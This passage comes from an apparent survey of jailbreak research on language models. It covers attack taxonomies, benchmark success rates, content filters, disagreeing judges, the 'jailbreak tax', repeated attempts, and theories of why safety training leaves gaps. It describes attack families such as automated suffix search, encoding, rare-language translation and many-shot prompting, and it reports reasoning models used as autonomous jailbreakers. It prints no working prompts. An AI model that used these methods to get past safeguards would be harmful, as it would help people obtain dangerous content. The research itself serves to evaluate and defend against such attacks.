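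Classifying attacks by the weakness they exploit has a drawback. Researchers can't see the weakness in a prompt, so they have to infer it, and they reach different conclusions. Zhou and colleagues have no category for weak robustness. They place GCG, a well-known program that searches for attack text automatically, under both learned human habits and the lack of reconsideration, although its output is often gibberish that resembles no human habit. They also assign more than one weakness to 31 of the 43 methods. The categories are hypotheses about causes, and a developer should test them before relying on them.

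Form is easier to agree on, so it is the better basis for labelling logs, following trends and training detectors. Giarrusso and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-5 to spot jailbreak attempts in 91 conversations where an attack had succeeded. It recognised 65.9 per cent without their list of techniques in its instructions and 78.0 per cent with it. It was much worse at naming the techniques, finding only 22 per cent of the broad families without the list and 26 per cent with it.

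Benchmarks also need to count each attack once. Maple and colleagues use a scheme of four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms, and assign each attack only to its dominant mechanism. MLCommons (2026) argues that such a scheme determines which attacks a benchmark covers and in what balance. Assigning one mechanism per attack makes coverage easy to check, but it simplifies the prompts in which users combine several mechanisms.

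### What the collections miss

Forums over-represent prompts that work for any request, because these are useful to strangers, while someone who writes a prompt for a single purpose has little reason to post it. People who want an attack to keep working also have a reason to keep it private, as the Discord group did. Public logs have a similar gap, since anyone planning a serious crime has good reason to avoid a chatbot whose operators publish the conversations.

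The collections also contain little evidence of motive, so a count of jailbreak prompts does not show how many people wanted dangerous material. Many of the FlowGPT prompts were for sexual stories, and *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) discusses people who use jailbreaks on social media to expose accounts secretly run by a language model.

Claims that a shared jailbreak works are unreliable. Shen and colleagues found that comments under shared jailbreaks were often about whether the prompt worked, and some prompts in their tests made the model refuse questions it would otherwise have answered. Website votes reflect a prompt's popularity as well as whether it works. Published success rates are also unreliable, though less so. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the rates in the papers that introduced an attack, partly because newer models resist older attacks and partly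 because some researchers count any answer that isn't an explicit refusal as a success.

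## Laboratory comparisons and what their success rates count

Forum posts and chat logs record attempts in which the requests, models and wording all vary at once, so researchers cannot use them to tell whether one attack works better than another. Laboratory comparisons hold most of these factors fixed. Researchers apply several attacks to each request on a set list of forbidden requests, send the resulting prompts to several models, have a judge mark every answer, and calculate the attack success rate.

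A success rate measures the whole set-up, not just the attack. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 papers with large experiments of its own, describes each result as a combination of model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge. The success rates of two attacks are comparable only if the other four match, and in the published literature they rarely do.

### From automated search to shared benchmarks

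Until 2023, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand. That year, Zou, Wang and colleagues published GCG, a program that generates them automatically. It repeatedly adjusts a piece of text attached to the request so that the model becomes more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. GCG mattered because using it took no ingenuity, and because text found on open-weight models sometimes worked on closed models whose parameters the researchers had never seen, which showed that the weakness was not limited to one company's training.

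Many other search methods followed, and their inventors mostly chose their own lists of requests and judges to test them. HarmBench (2024) was an attempt to standardize these tests. It has 400 written requests, 320 of them reserved for testing, and a classifier trained to judge the answers. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* entry, the original evaluation applied 16 attack methods to the requests, while a later Stanford leaderboard gives the same requests to 81 models without any attack and grades the answers with a different classifier. A "HarmBench score" can therefore reflect either how well a model resists attacks or only how readily it refuses plain requests. The lab lists the version without attacks as saturated, meaning it no longer separates models well.

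### Results by attack and by model

For JailbreakRadar, Chu and colleagues ran 17 attacks on nine models with their 160 forbidden questions, and used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The table groups the attacks by where the prompt comes from. Each range gives the lowest and highest success rates among the attacks in a group, with each attack's rate averaged over the models.

| Source of the prompt | Attacks | Questions answered |
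|---|---|---|
| Plain question, no attack | – | 42% |
| Copied from a prompt-sharing website | 3 | 43–62% |
| Encoded, or translated into a rare language | 3 | 16–30% |
| Split up and reworded | 1 | 63% |
| Automated search starting from known jailbreaks | 3 | 58–87% |
| Automated search from scratch, guided by feedback | 4 | 45–65% |
| Written by a model trained to attack | 2 | 34–56% |
| Plain question, 50 different generation settings | 1 | 68% |

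Four of the 17 attacks did worse than asking the question directly. Encoded prompts mostly failed because the weaker models could not read them. Translated prompts got GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer more than three quarters of the questions, but Llama 2 answered only 8 per cent, so more capable models may be more vulnerable to this family of attacks. The comparison is a little uneven because five of the attacks need access to a model's internals or settings, and their averages cover only the five open-weight models.

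The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of attack. DeepSeek-V3 answered 75 per cent of the questions on average across the attacks, and Llama 3.1 answered 26 per cent. Llama 3.1 answered none of the questions when they came with one of the copied prompts, but 39 per cent without them. Chu and colleagues infer that the model had learned to react to the jailbreak text itself, much as GPT-3.5 did by November 2023. The most successful attack, a search that starts from a known jailbreak, still got Llama 3.1 to answer 55 per cent.

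Hong and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, with 20 attacks and 100 requests. They chose half of the requests because models tended to answer them when asked plainly and half because models tended to refuse them, so the overall level of their rates reflects that choice. Their main contribution is to follow each request through the experiment. An attack can turn a safe answer into a harmful one, but it can also turn a harmful answer into a safe one, usually because the model no longer understands what it has to do. The success rate under attack, A, is then

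A = C + I − S

where C is the share of requests that get a harmful answer when asked plainly, I is the share that become harmful under the attack, and S is the share that stop being harmful.

Across 16 attacks, six models that the researchers reached through online services gave harmful answers to an average of 26.5 per cent of attacked requests. This figure is the 10.3 per cent of requests that drew harmful answers without an attack, plus the 20.4 per cent that did so only when attacked, minus the 4.2 per cent that stopped doing so when attacked. For five small open-weight models that the researchers ran themselves, the same sum was 36.0 + 21.2 − 20.3, or about 37 per cent. The attacks produced new harmful answers at almost the same rate in both groups, but the small models were more willing to answer plain requests and more easily confused by rewritten ones. One of them, Ministral-8B, gave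 harmful answers to 55 per cent of the plain requests and 25 per cent of the attacked ones. Judged only by the second figure, it would seem safer than GPT-4.1, which went from 12 to 39 per cent.

An average over attacks can also be far lower than the success rate of the worst attack, which is the one an attacker will look for. GPT-5.2 gave no harmful answers to plain requests, and attacks on it succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on average, but one automated search reached 42 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 11 per cent, with a worst case of 68 per cent. The worst attack also differed from model to model, so a developer cannot learn much about its own model from the attack that worked best on another developer's.

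These studies do not show which attack family is strongest. In Hong and colleagues' results for the online services, disguised wording produced new harmful answers to 26 per cent of requests, splitting and concealment to 20 per cent, and prompts refined with the help of another language model to 19 per cent. In a related comparison, disguised wording led by 2.3 percentage points, but it fell 1.7 points behind when a single method was excluded. Small changes in configuration also affected success rates. One attack uses a helper model to write part of its prompt, and its success against the same target ranged from 27 to 61 per cent depending on which of four helpers the researchers used.

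Some findings recur across comparisons. Widely shared prompts work poorly on models with strong refusal training, while methods that adapt to the target hold up better. Disguising a request works only if the model can decode it. Success rates vary greatly between models in every comparison, even on the gravest subjects. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, a test of ten commercial models on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, reports success rates from 2 per cent for Claude Opus 4 to 96 per cent for the weakest model.

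### Results by category of content

Chu and colleagues' data look quite different by category than on average, where jailbreaks seem to make only a modest difference (42 per cent for plain questions and 54 per cent under attack). The table gives 12 of their 16 categories.

| Category | No attack | Average under attack | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activities | 3% | 42% | +39 |
| Hate, unfairness or harassment | 6% | 40% | +34 |
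| Terrorist content | 8% | 37% | +29 |
| Disinformation | 8% | 49% | +41 |
| Privacy breach | 8% | 43% | +35 |
| Physical harm | 10% | 42% | +32 |
| Malicious software | 15% | 47% | +32 |
| Third-party rights | 29% | 54% | +25 |
| Adult content | 83% | 64% | −19 |
| Political activities | 86% | 70% | −16 |
| Impersonation | 88% | 64% | −24 |
| Undisclosed use of AI | 94% | 67% | −27 |

The attacks raised the share of answered questions by 25 to 41 percentage points for content that models usually refuse. They lowered it for content that models usually provide, because there was little refusal to overcome and the attack text could only interfere with the answer. Averaging the two kinds of content cancels much of the effect, so the overall rate depends heavily on how many of the questions are ones that models usually answer anyway.

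Terrorist content was the hardest category to draw out, at 37 per cent under attack, and hate was the next hardest. This is only slightly reassuring about incitement, since the figure without an attack was 8 per cent. The nine models also differed greatly. Vicuna, an early open-weight model, answered 68 per cent of the terrorism questions under attack, while Llama 3.1 answered 9 per cent.

On Llama 3.1, the usual ranking of attacks did not hold for questions about terrorism. The search method that did best overall got no answers, while translation into a rare language got answers to 40 per cent of them. Chu and colleagues suggest that the model's training had made it especially sensitive to certain English phrases, which the search method leaves in place and translation removes. The category has only ten questions, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that some refusals depend on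 surface wording.

Other studies also found that models refuse most plain requests for serious harm. Their rankings of the harm categories vary more, partly because they define the categories differently. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found that 95.7 per cent of responses on misinformation were safe, which is close to Chu and colleagues' result for plain questions about disinformation. In a combined category of privacy and impersonation, it found that only 24.3 per cent were safe. But in Chu and colleagues' data, models answered 8 per cent of plain questions about breaching privacy and 88 per cent of those about impersonation, so the low score for the combined category may be a poor measure of safety on privacy.

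Weapons are harder to compare with other categories of harmful content. In the CBRN study, the ten models answered 33.8 per cent of direct requests, far more than Chu and colleagues found for illegal activities or physical harm. The share rose to 86 per cent under one attack that uses fictional framing. Technical questions about weapons can resemble ordinary science questions, which may be why the models answered so many of them without any attack.

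### Reasoning models as attackers

In the comparisons so far, a person designed each attack even if a program carried it out. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, left most of the planning to four reasoning models. Each attacker held ten-turn conversations with nine target models, covering 70 harmful requests in seven categories. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 scored the answers from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also an attacker and a target, and Grok 3 was also a target, so both scored some of their own answers. Only the top score counted as a success, and it required detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

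The headline success rate of 97.14 per cent means that 68 of the 70 requests got a top score from at least one pairing of attacker and target. With 36 pairings and ten turns each, every request had up to 360 chances. The results for single targets are more informative, though even these count a success by any of the four attackers. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring answer to 2.86 per cent of the requests (two of the 70), o4-mini to 34 per cent, GPT-4o to 61 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 to 90 per cent. When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, the highest rate was 4.28 per cent, so the higher rates came from the conversations.

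The attackers varied just as much, and general ability did not guarantee skill at this task. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90 per cent of the requests against at least one target, though it sometimes stopped after a success and cited safety concerns. Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 13 per cent because it tended to reveal its plan to the target or lose track of its role as the attacker.

Across all the targets, 7.9 per cent of answers about cybercrime got the top score, compared with 2.3 per cent of those about drugs. These percentages are far lower than the others because they count every turn of every conversation, including the greetings. Comparing them with the 97 per cent shows how much the choice of denominator can change a rate calculated from the same answers.

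The study supports a narrower conclusion than its headline. A person with no expertise in jailbreaking could use a 2025 reasoning model to get past the refusals of several popular models from the same year. One of the nine targets largely resisted. The researchers accessed the targets with a simple system prompt and did not test what a provider's filters would have caught.

### Adding filters to the test

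Most comparisons test attacks on a model alone, although companies usually add filters to theirs. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) addressed this gap by filtering both the prompt and the answer. They combined ten attacks, seven models and six filters, and paired each of 417 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. They argue that an attack should count as successful only if both the prompt and the answer pass the filter and the answer is harmful.

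Many attacks with high success rates do far worse when they must also get past a filter. One search method drew harmful answers from GPT-4 Turbo for 97 per cent of requests, but Llama Guard, a small filter from Meta, caught nearly all of the attempts. Attacks that hide their purpose did better. One that turns the request into a coding task succeeded with GPT-4o 71 per cent of the time. Llama Guard flagged only 39 per cent of those prompts but 85 per cent of the answers, and 13 per cent of attempts passed both checks. Checking the answer is especially useful against disguised requests because the harmful content is usually in plain form by then.

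The study's pass rates cover all attempts, including those that the model refused or misunderstood, so they do not measure the share of attacks that succeeded from start to finish. That share cannot be larger than either the pass rate or the success rate without a filter, and it may be much smaller than both. A few printed values are also impossible. For one attack on GPT-4 Turbo, the study reports that Llama Guard flagged 92 per cent of the prompts, which would let at most 8 per cent of attempts past both checks, but it gives the figure as 21 per cent. The overall pattern is too strong to depend on such errors, but small differences between filters may not be real.

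The test needs harmless requests because a filter that blocks everything would stop every attack. On ordinary prompts without a jailbreak, Llama Guard caught 96 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the harmless ones. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, caught 99 per cent and wrongly flagged 14 per cent. It also took about seven seconds per case, while Llama Guard took a few hundredths of a second. Many of the wrongly flagged requests involved alarming topics in history or medicine, such as a request for a poem about the Holocaust.

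Xin and colleagues list PromptGuard, another filter from Meta, among the most effective filters. It flagged almost every attack prompt, but it also flagged 100 per cent of the harmless prompts, so its high detection rate does not show that it can tell the two apart. Chu and colleagues tested a filter of the same name and found that it stopped nearly all the attacks derived from known jailbreaks but had little effect on some others, reducing one search method's success rate only from 65 to 59 per cent. PromptGuard sorts prompts into harmless text, injected instructions and jailbreaks, and the results may differ because the two teams counted different labels as an alarm.

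Chu and colleagues also ran eight defences together. The success rates of attacks based on known jailbreaks fell to almost zero, but four other attacks still succeeded 16 to 36 per cent of the time. The defences look less effective here than in Xin and colleagues' results, but the question list may explain part of the gap. Chu and colleagues count an answer about political campaigning as a successful jailbreak, and a filter for dangerous content is not meant to block such an answer.

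Defences usually reduce performance on harmless tasks, but the size of the loss depends on their design. Hong and colleagues measured this loss. A crude filter that looks for refusals and forbidden phrases in the answer cut the average attack success rate for the online services from 26.5 to 2.7 per cent, but it also cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 61 percentage points. A method that first assesses a prompt's intent and risk did much better on the small open-weight models. It reduced the success rate from 38 to 7 per cent and lowered accuracy by four points, though the loss was 10 to 12 points on tasks that required following detailed instructions.

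The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026 accounts for this trade-off in its score. It combines five tests. Four are adapted from public tests, and the company wrote the fifth, which checks whether models keep refusing under common attack techniques. The index covered 56 models at launch.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without filters, to imitate what a motivated attacker could do. This is realistic, but a closed model may score better than an open one because of its developer's filters rather than better refusal training, so comparing how well companies train their models requires a different test.

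How a tester records blocked prompts can skew the result. One of the public tests behind the index is FORTRESS, from Scale Labs. In its original version, a blocked harmful prompt gets a harm score of 0, which helps the model, but a blocked harmless prompt does not count as a refusal. A provider whose filter blocks too much therefore gets a better harm score without a higher refusal rate.

### Judges that disagree

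When researchers have tens of thousands of answers to mark, they nearly always use a program. The simplest kind looks for stock refusal phrases and counts any answer without one as a success. This method wrongly counts harmless or muddled answers as jailbreaks and can miss harmful ones that open with a warning. Warnings are common; in Hagendorff and colleagues' conversations, Grok 3 added a disclaimer to 60 per cent of its answers, although it was among the models that refused least.

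A language model used as a judge can assess the meaning of an answer, but its verdict depends on the text it is given. Hong and colleagues showed this by marking the same saved answers several times. The answers came from four versions of an attack that rewrites a request as a different-looking task. HarmBench's classifier takes a description of the forbidden behaviour and the model's answer. It counted 3 to 18 per cent of the answers as harmful when the description was the original request, and 83 to 94 per cent when it was the full attack prompt. A third judge, given only the answer, counted 27 to 61 per cent.

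None of these figures is obviously the right one. A classifier given the attack prompt may label an answer harmful because of what the prompt contains, while one given only the original request may miss a harmful answer to the rewritten version. Hong and colleagues prefer the classifier given only the answer, which seems sensible for measuring what the model produced, but they have not yet compared any of the three with human judgments.

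The choice of judge can even determine whether a defence appears to work, so a developer could truthfully report whichever result they chose. One method that Hong and colleagues tested adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt. When scored by their main judge, it increased harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points. It had no clear effect with HarmBench's classifier, and showed an improvement of 2.0 points with the judge that looks for refusal phrases.

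Judges agree more in other studies, though how much depends on what the researchers ask of them. Hagendorff and colleagues' three judges gave broadly similar scores, with a correlation measure averaging 0.88, where 1 is perfect. They agreed only moderately on exact categories, at 0.52 after allowing for chance. The lower figure is more relevant because the study counted only the top score as a success. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs* puts the agreement of automated judges at 70 to 93 per cent, depending on the implementation.

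A judge that is 93 per cent accurate can still be useless for a model that rarely fails. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers to attack prompts and 20 of them are harmful. A judge catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 980 safe answers, which is 49. It counts 67 successes, or 6.7 per cent, when the true rate is 2 per cent. Nearly three quarters of those successes are false alarms, even though the judge marked 95 per cent of the answers correctly. For a model that fails half the time, the same error rates would barely change the result.

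Most of the latest models have success rates in the range where this matters. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, measures how often a single attempt with a known attack breaks a model's safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. For models released in November 2026, it reports rates of 1.4 and 2.9 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 and 6.2 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. A difference of one or two points between such models could come entirely from the judge's scoring.

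### Empty answers and the jailbreak tax

A model can agree to a forbidden request and then provide nothing useful. It may rephrase the question, give only generalities or invent the details. Many judges count such an answer as a success because the model did not refuse.

Souly, Lu and colleagues built StrongREJECT (2024) to separate these empty jailbreaks from real ones. The judge first decides whether the model refused. If it did, the score is 0. Otherwise the judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the benchmark converts the total to a scale from 0 to 1:

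score = (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

An agreeable but vague answer with ratings of 1 and 2 scores 0.125, while a judge that only looks for refusals would count it as a full success. Souly and colleagues found that earlier judging methods greatly overstated how well many jailbreaks worked, compared with human ratings. But a judge without specialist knowledge may still give full marks to convincing instructions that would fail.

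They also noticed that the attacks best at getting past refusals tended to make the model less capable. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss the jailbreak tax and measured it with a neat substitution. Nobody can safely check thousands of weapon instructions, so they made models refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, jailbroke them and marked the answers against the known solutions. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

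tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses after a jailbreak. If a model normally solves 90 per cent of a set of problems and solves 54 per cent after a jailbreak, the tax is 40 per cent. In the worst reported case, accuracy fell by 92 per cent. Other attacks reduced accuracy only slightly, so the tax depends on the attack and is not a general protection.

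The likely reasons are the same as for Hong and colleagues' small models. Decoding a disguised request or keeping up a persona uses some of the model's capacity, and a long or garbled prompt may obscure the question. More capable models may lose less of their ability under the same attack. It is uncertain how well the results for mathematics carry over to chemistry, though both require getting many consecutive steps right.

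The jailbreak tax, the loss of accuracy that a jailbreak causes, matters much more for instructions, which have to be correct, than for incitement. An attack that greatly reduces the model's accuracy may therefore produce dangerous answers to only half of a benchmark's requests.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* makes the same point about weapons, saying that "confident nonsense carries no uplift". It describes a pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, which graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models on a list of 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism. Grading each response by what it would contribute takes far more work than counting refusals.

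### One attempt or a hundred

Published rates usually describe a single attempt at each request, but a real attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a probability p = 0.02 of success, the chance of at least one success is about 18 per cent after ten attempts and about 87 per cent (1 − 0.98^100) after 100. A model that withstands 98 of every 100 attacks would therefore offer little protection against someone willing to make 100 attempts.

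Attempts are not independent in practice, so the formula can be badly wrong. If the attacker repeats the same prompt and the provider has turned off the randomness in choosing tokens, the model gives essentially the same answer each time. Even with randomness, the formula can fail because some requests are harder than others. In Chu and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 answered 39 per cent of the plain questions on one try. With 50 tries at each question under different settings, it answered 44 per cent at least once, whereas independent attempts would have produced at least one answer to practically all of them. The model answered some questions readily and refused most of the others however often the researchers asked.

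An average of 2 per cent could similarly mean that half the requests succeed 4 per cent of the time and the other half never do. After 100 attempts at each, about 49 per cent of the requests would have succeeded at least once, rather than 87 per cent. Applying the formula to the average p overestimates this share whenever p varies between requests and each request keeps its own p from one attempt to the next.

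Success also varies between people. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of about 1,260 each, and broke a model's safeguards with 2.8 per cent of them. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26 per cent, ever succeeded. If every message had had an independent 2.8 per cent chance of working, 100 messages would have given a participant a 94 per cent chance of at least one break. Many of those who failed probably gave up after a few messages, but the successful participants averaged 133 breaks each, which suggests that people reused what worked.

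An attacker who reads each refusal and adjusts the next prompt may become more likely to succeed with every attempt, and a prompt that finally works can be reused for many later requests. The provider may also learn from the attempts and close the account. Because the single-attempt rate measures none of these effects, it is a poor forecast of what a determined person will achieve, though it is a fair way to compare models under identical conditions.

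Some testers have begun to measure attackers' effort directly. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them reliably. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading each jailbreak separately, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026). The proposed scale resembles the one security specialists use for software flaws and covers how much capability the jailbreak gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

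## Theories of why safety training leaves gaps

Attacks as different as a persona and a cipher can work on the same model. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces these failures of safety training to two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, which later researchers have used to classify attacks.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

A chat model is trained to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these objectives are usually compatible. According to the competing objectives theory, a jailbreak prompt is worded to make them conflict, so that the model can refuse only by breaking an instruction it has learned to follow or by writing something very unlikely to come next in the text. If the training to follow instructions or continue the text has a stronger effect than the training to refuse, the model answers.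 The first few words of the response matter most, because people in the training text rarely begin to comply and then abruptly refuse.

Mismatched generalisation, which involves no such conflict, can occur when a model learns from pretraining to follow instructions in a code or a rare language but is never trained to refuse requests in it.

Most of the nine attack families fit one of the two causes. Wei and colleagues explain personas and special modes by competing objectives, and disguised or split requests by mismatched generalisation. Peláez-González and colleagues attribute harmful requests framed as educational questions to competing objectives. Persuasion and gradual escalation probably have the same cause, though Wei and colleagues tested neither. Long runs of examples and machine-searched text seem to fit both causes. A long run of examples uses the model's tendency to continue a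 pattern to override refusal, but prompts of that length are probably also rare in safety training. Machine-searched text is as unfamiliar from safety training as a cipher, but it works by getting the model to begin its reply with agreement.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea by using it to design attacks. They tried 30 kinds of prompt, including the plain request, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and labelled the answers by hand. The 32 harmful requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming, so the companies had probably trained against similar ones. Asked plainly, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 and Claude none. The strongest attack combined techniques that exploit both causes, and succeeded on 94 per cent of the requests with GPT-4 and 81 per cent with Claude. For every request, at least one attack worked on each model. On a further 317 requests, which both models refused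 when asked plainly, at least one of the three best attacks worked on 96 per cent with GPT-4 and 99 per cent with Claude.

To test the theory, the researchers changed only the part of a prompt that should matter if the theory is right, since high success rates alone would not confirm it. One attack relies on the model staying consistent with an agreeable opening. With GPT-4, it worked on seven of the 32 requests, but on only two when the researchers replaced that opening with a neutral greeting. Another attack restricts the answer's phrasing to rule out the usual refusals. It worked on eight requests, and on none when the researchers reversed the restrictions.

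Results on encoded requests support the second cause. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not decode them and answered 3 per cent, while the more capable GPT-4 answered 34 per cent. Wei and colleagues conclude that bigger models and more data will not close the gaps by themselves, because the conflict between objectives is part of how developers train models and every new ability may fall outside safety training. They argue that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter can't flag a request written in a code it can't decode.

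Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is indirect. They could not see the companies' training data, so they inferred that it lacked encoded requests partly from the success of encoded attacks. They also counted any answer on the topic as a success, whether or not it was accurate. Their finding that some attack always worked applies only to someone willing to try up to 28 of them. A determined attacker could easily do that, but an account ban could stop them first.

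### The mixture argument

A developer could respond to each successful attack with more training. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether any amount of such training could rule out every attack. They describe the model's probability distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

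P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The weight α is the badly behaved part's share before anyone enters a prompt, and safety training makes it small. The two parts are a way of describing the model's probabilities, not separate components inside the model.

A prompt changes the weights because it is evidence about which part is producing the text. If each sentence of the prompt is k times as probable under P₋ as under P₊, then after n sentences the odds in favour of the badly behaved part are

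odds = α / (1 − α) × kⁿ

Suppose α is 0.001 and each sentence multiplies the odds of bad behaviour by 4. The odds start at about 1 to 1,000. Five sentences multiply them by 4⁵, or 1,024, which makes them about even. After ten sentences they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour. If further training makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer, cutting α to one in a million, the attacker needs only five more sentences to reach even odds, or ten in total.

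Wolf and colleagues prove a general version. They show that some prompt will bring the model's behaviour within a margin ε of the badly behaved part's, and that its length in sentences need be no more than about

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Here β is a lower limit on how much each sentence adds, on average, to the logarithm of the odds. In the example it would be log 4, or about 1.4. The required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so a few sentences may be enough to elicit even very rare behaviour.

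Other precautions lengthen the attack without preventing it. If the developer puts safety instructions before the user's prompt, the attacker needs extra text in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the developer generates several answers and picks the best-behaved one, the extra length grows with the logarithm of the number of answers. In a conversation, the model's refusals are evidence for the well-behaved part, so an attacker who starts with too weak a prompt has to write more later.

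Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta. They could not extract its badly behaved part, so they trained a copy to show an unwanted attitude and used sentences from the copy as prompts. The original model moved towards the copy's behaviour within about three sentences, and standard safety instructions delayed this by about one more sentence. The attitudes they tested concerned agreeableness and immigration, which are very different from weapon instructions.

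The proof requires the badly behaved part to stay bad under any prompt, to remain distinguishable from the rest, and to have a weight α above zero. It is hard to check whether a real model contains such a part. Language models give every token at least a tiny probability, but that does not mean they contain a coherent body of bad behaviour with its own weight.

Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem is of limited use to a real attacker. It shows that a suitable prompt exists and how to produce one by sampling from the badly behaved part, but a customer of a closed model cannot do this sampling. The prompt also has to resemble the unwanted behaviour, so someone who wants propaganda may have to supply several sentences of it first, and gains less from the model.

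### How long runs of examples wear down refusal

The closest measured counterpart to the mixture argument is the attack that fills a prompt with many examples of an assistant complying. Anil et al. (2024), in *Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found that its effectiveness follows a power law for up to hundreds of examples. The measure is the negative log-likelihood L of a harmful answer, which falls towards zero as the model comes to find that answer more probable. With n examples in the prompt,

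L(n) = C × n^(−a)

where C sets the starting level and a sets how fast L falls. Take C = 2 and a = 0.5, figures chosen only to show the arithmetic. With one example L is 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 14 per cent for the harmful answer. With 16 examples the probability is 61 per cent, and with 100 it is 82 per cent. Safety training that doubles C but leaves a alone makes the attacker use four times as many examples to reach the same point. A model that accepts long enough prompts would still give way.

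A power law is more gradual than the two-part mixture, in which behaviour changes quite suddenly once the evidence outweighs α. The mixture argument seems to predict the direction of the change correctly, but not its speed.

It therefore matters a good deal whether training can change *a*. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found that it can in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, although earlier work had suggested that fine-tuning changes only the starting level. They reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, then fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 training examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and attacks of this kind that each ended in a proper response. The decline in L became much flatter and often vanished. At the longest attack they could fit, usually 48 examples, the fine-tuned model almost never gave a harmful or insulting answer. It also refused fewer harmless requests than before.

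On one set of requests the decline continued more slowly, and Ackerman and Panickssery project that the model would start to fail at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They treat this as four times the model's maximum input, because they worked with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Meta released Llama 3.1 with a limit of 128,000 tokens, so an attack of that length is possible, but the prediction that it would work is extrapolated from much shorter prompts.

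### The computational limits of filters

If refusal training has gaps, a provider can try to cover them with filters. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that filters cannot guarantee safety for every possible model. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic device from the 1990s for sending messages that nobody can read until a set amount of computing has taken place. In the original version, the solver has to work out

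r^(2^t) mod n

which means squaring the number r, keeping the remainder after dividing by n, and repeating this t times. The number n is the product of two large primes. The maker of the puzzle knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut. Everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help.

Ball and colleagues imagine a harmful request hidden in a puzzle that takes time to solve, inside a prompt that looks ordinary. The model can solve the puzzle and obey the request, but a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve it in the time available, and without the solution it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one. Ball and colleagues think it is realistic to assume the filter is faster, because one as powerful as the model would cost about as much to run and would itself need aligning.

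Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check answers, including filters that run for longer than the model. The result requires the harm to be hard to recognise, and they note that a filter is trivial to build otherwise. This makes the result less relevant to incitement, because a leaflet has to be intelligible to its readers, and so usually to a filter too. It is more relevant to instructions, because an attacker might accept an answer in a hidden form and decode it later.

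Both proofs assume that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe and that the filter cannot look inside the model. They show only that vulnerable models can exist. The models in the proofs are built to find and solve hidden puzzles, and Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour is contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network in 2016. That is a fair reason for caution, but it isn't evidence of how often actual filters fail. Attackers can't use this method on a chat model that doesn't solve such puzzles, and a provider that owns both the model and the filter can let the filter use the model's internal activity. The result is best read as a warning against promising that an outside filter that uses little compute will stop every attack.

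### Refusal-escape directions

A perfectly aligned model would refuse a request only because of its harmful meaning, so no change that preserved the meaning could turn a refusal into an answer. In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) study how models depart from this ideal. A model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers before processing it. Chen and colleagues look for small changes to those numbers that make the model more likely to answer while it still interprets the request as harmful. They call these changes refusal-escape directions.

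Let g describe how the model's tendency to answer responds to small changes in the numbers. The refusal-escape direction R is what remains of g after removing the part that lies along meaning-changing directions:

R = g − (part of g that changes the harmful meaning)

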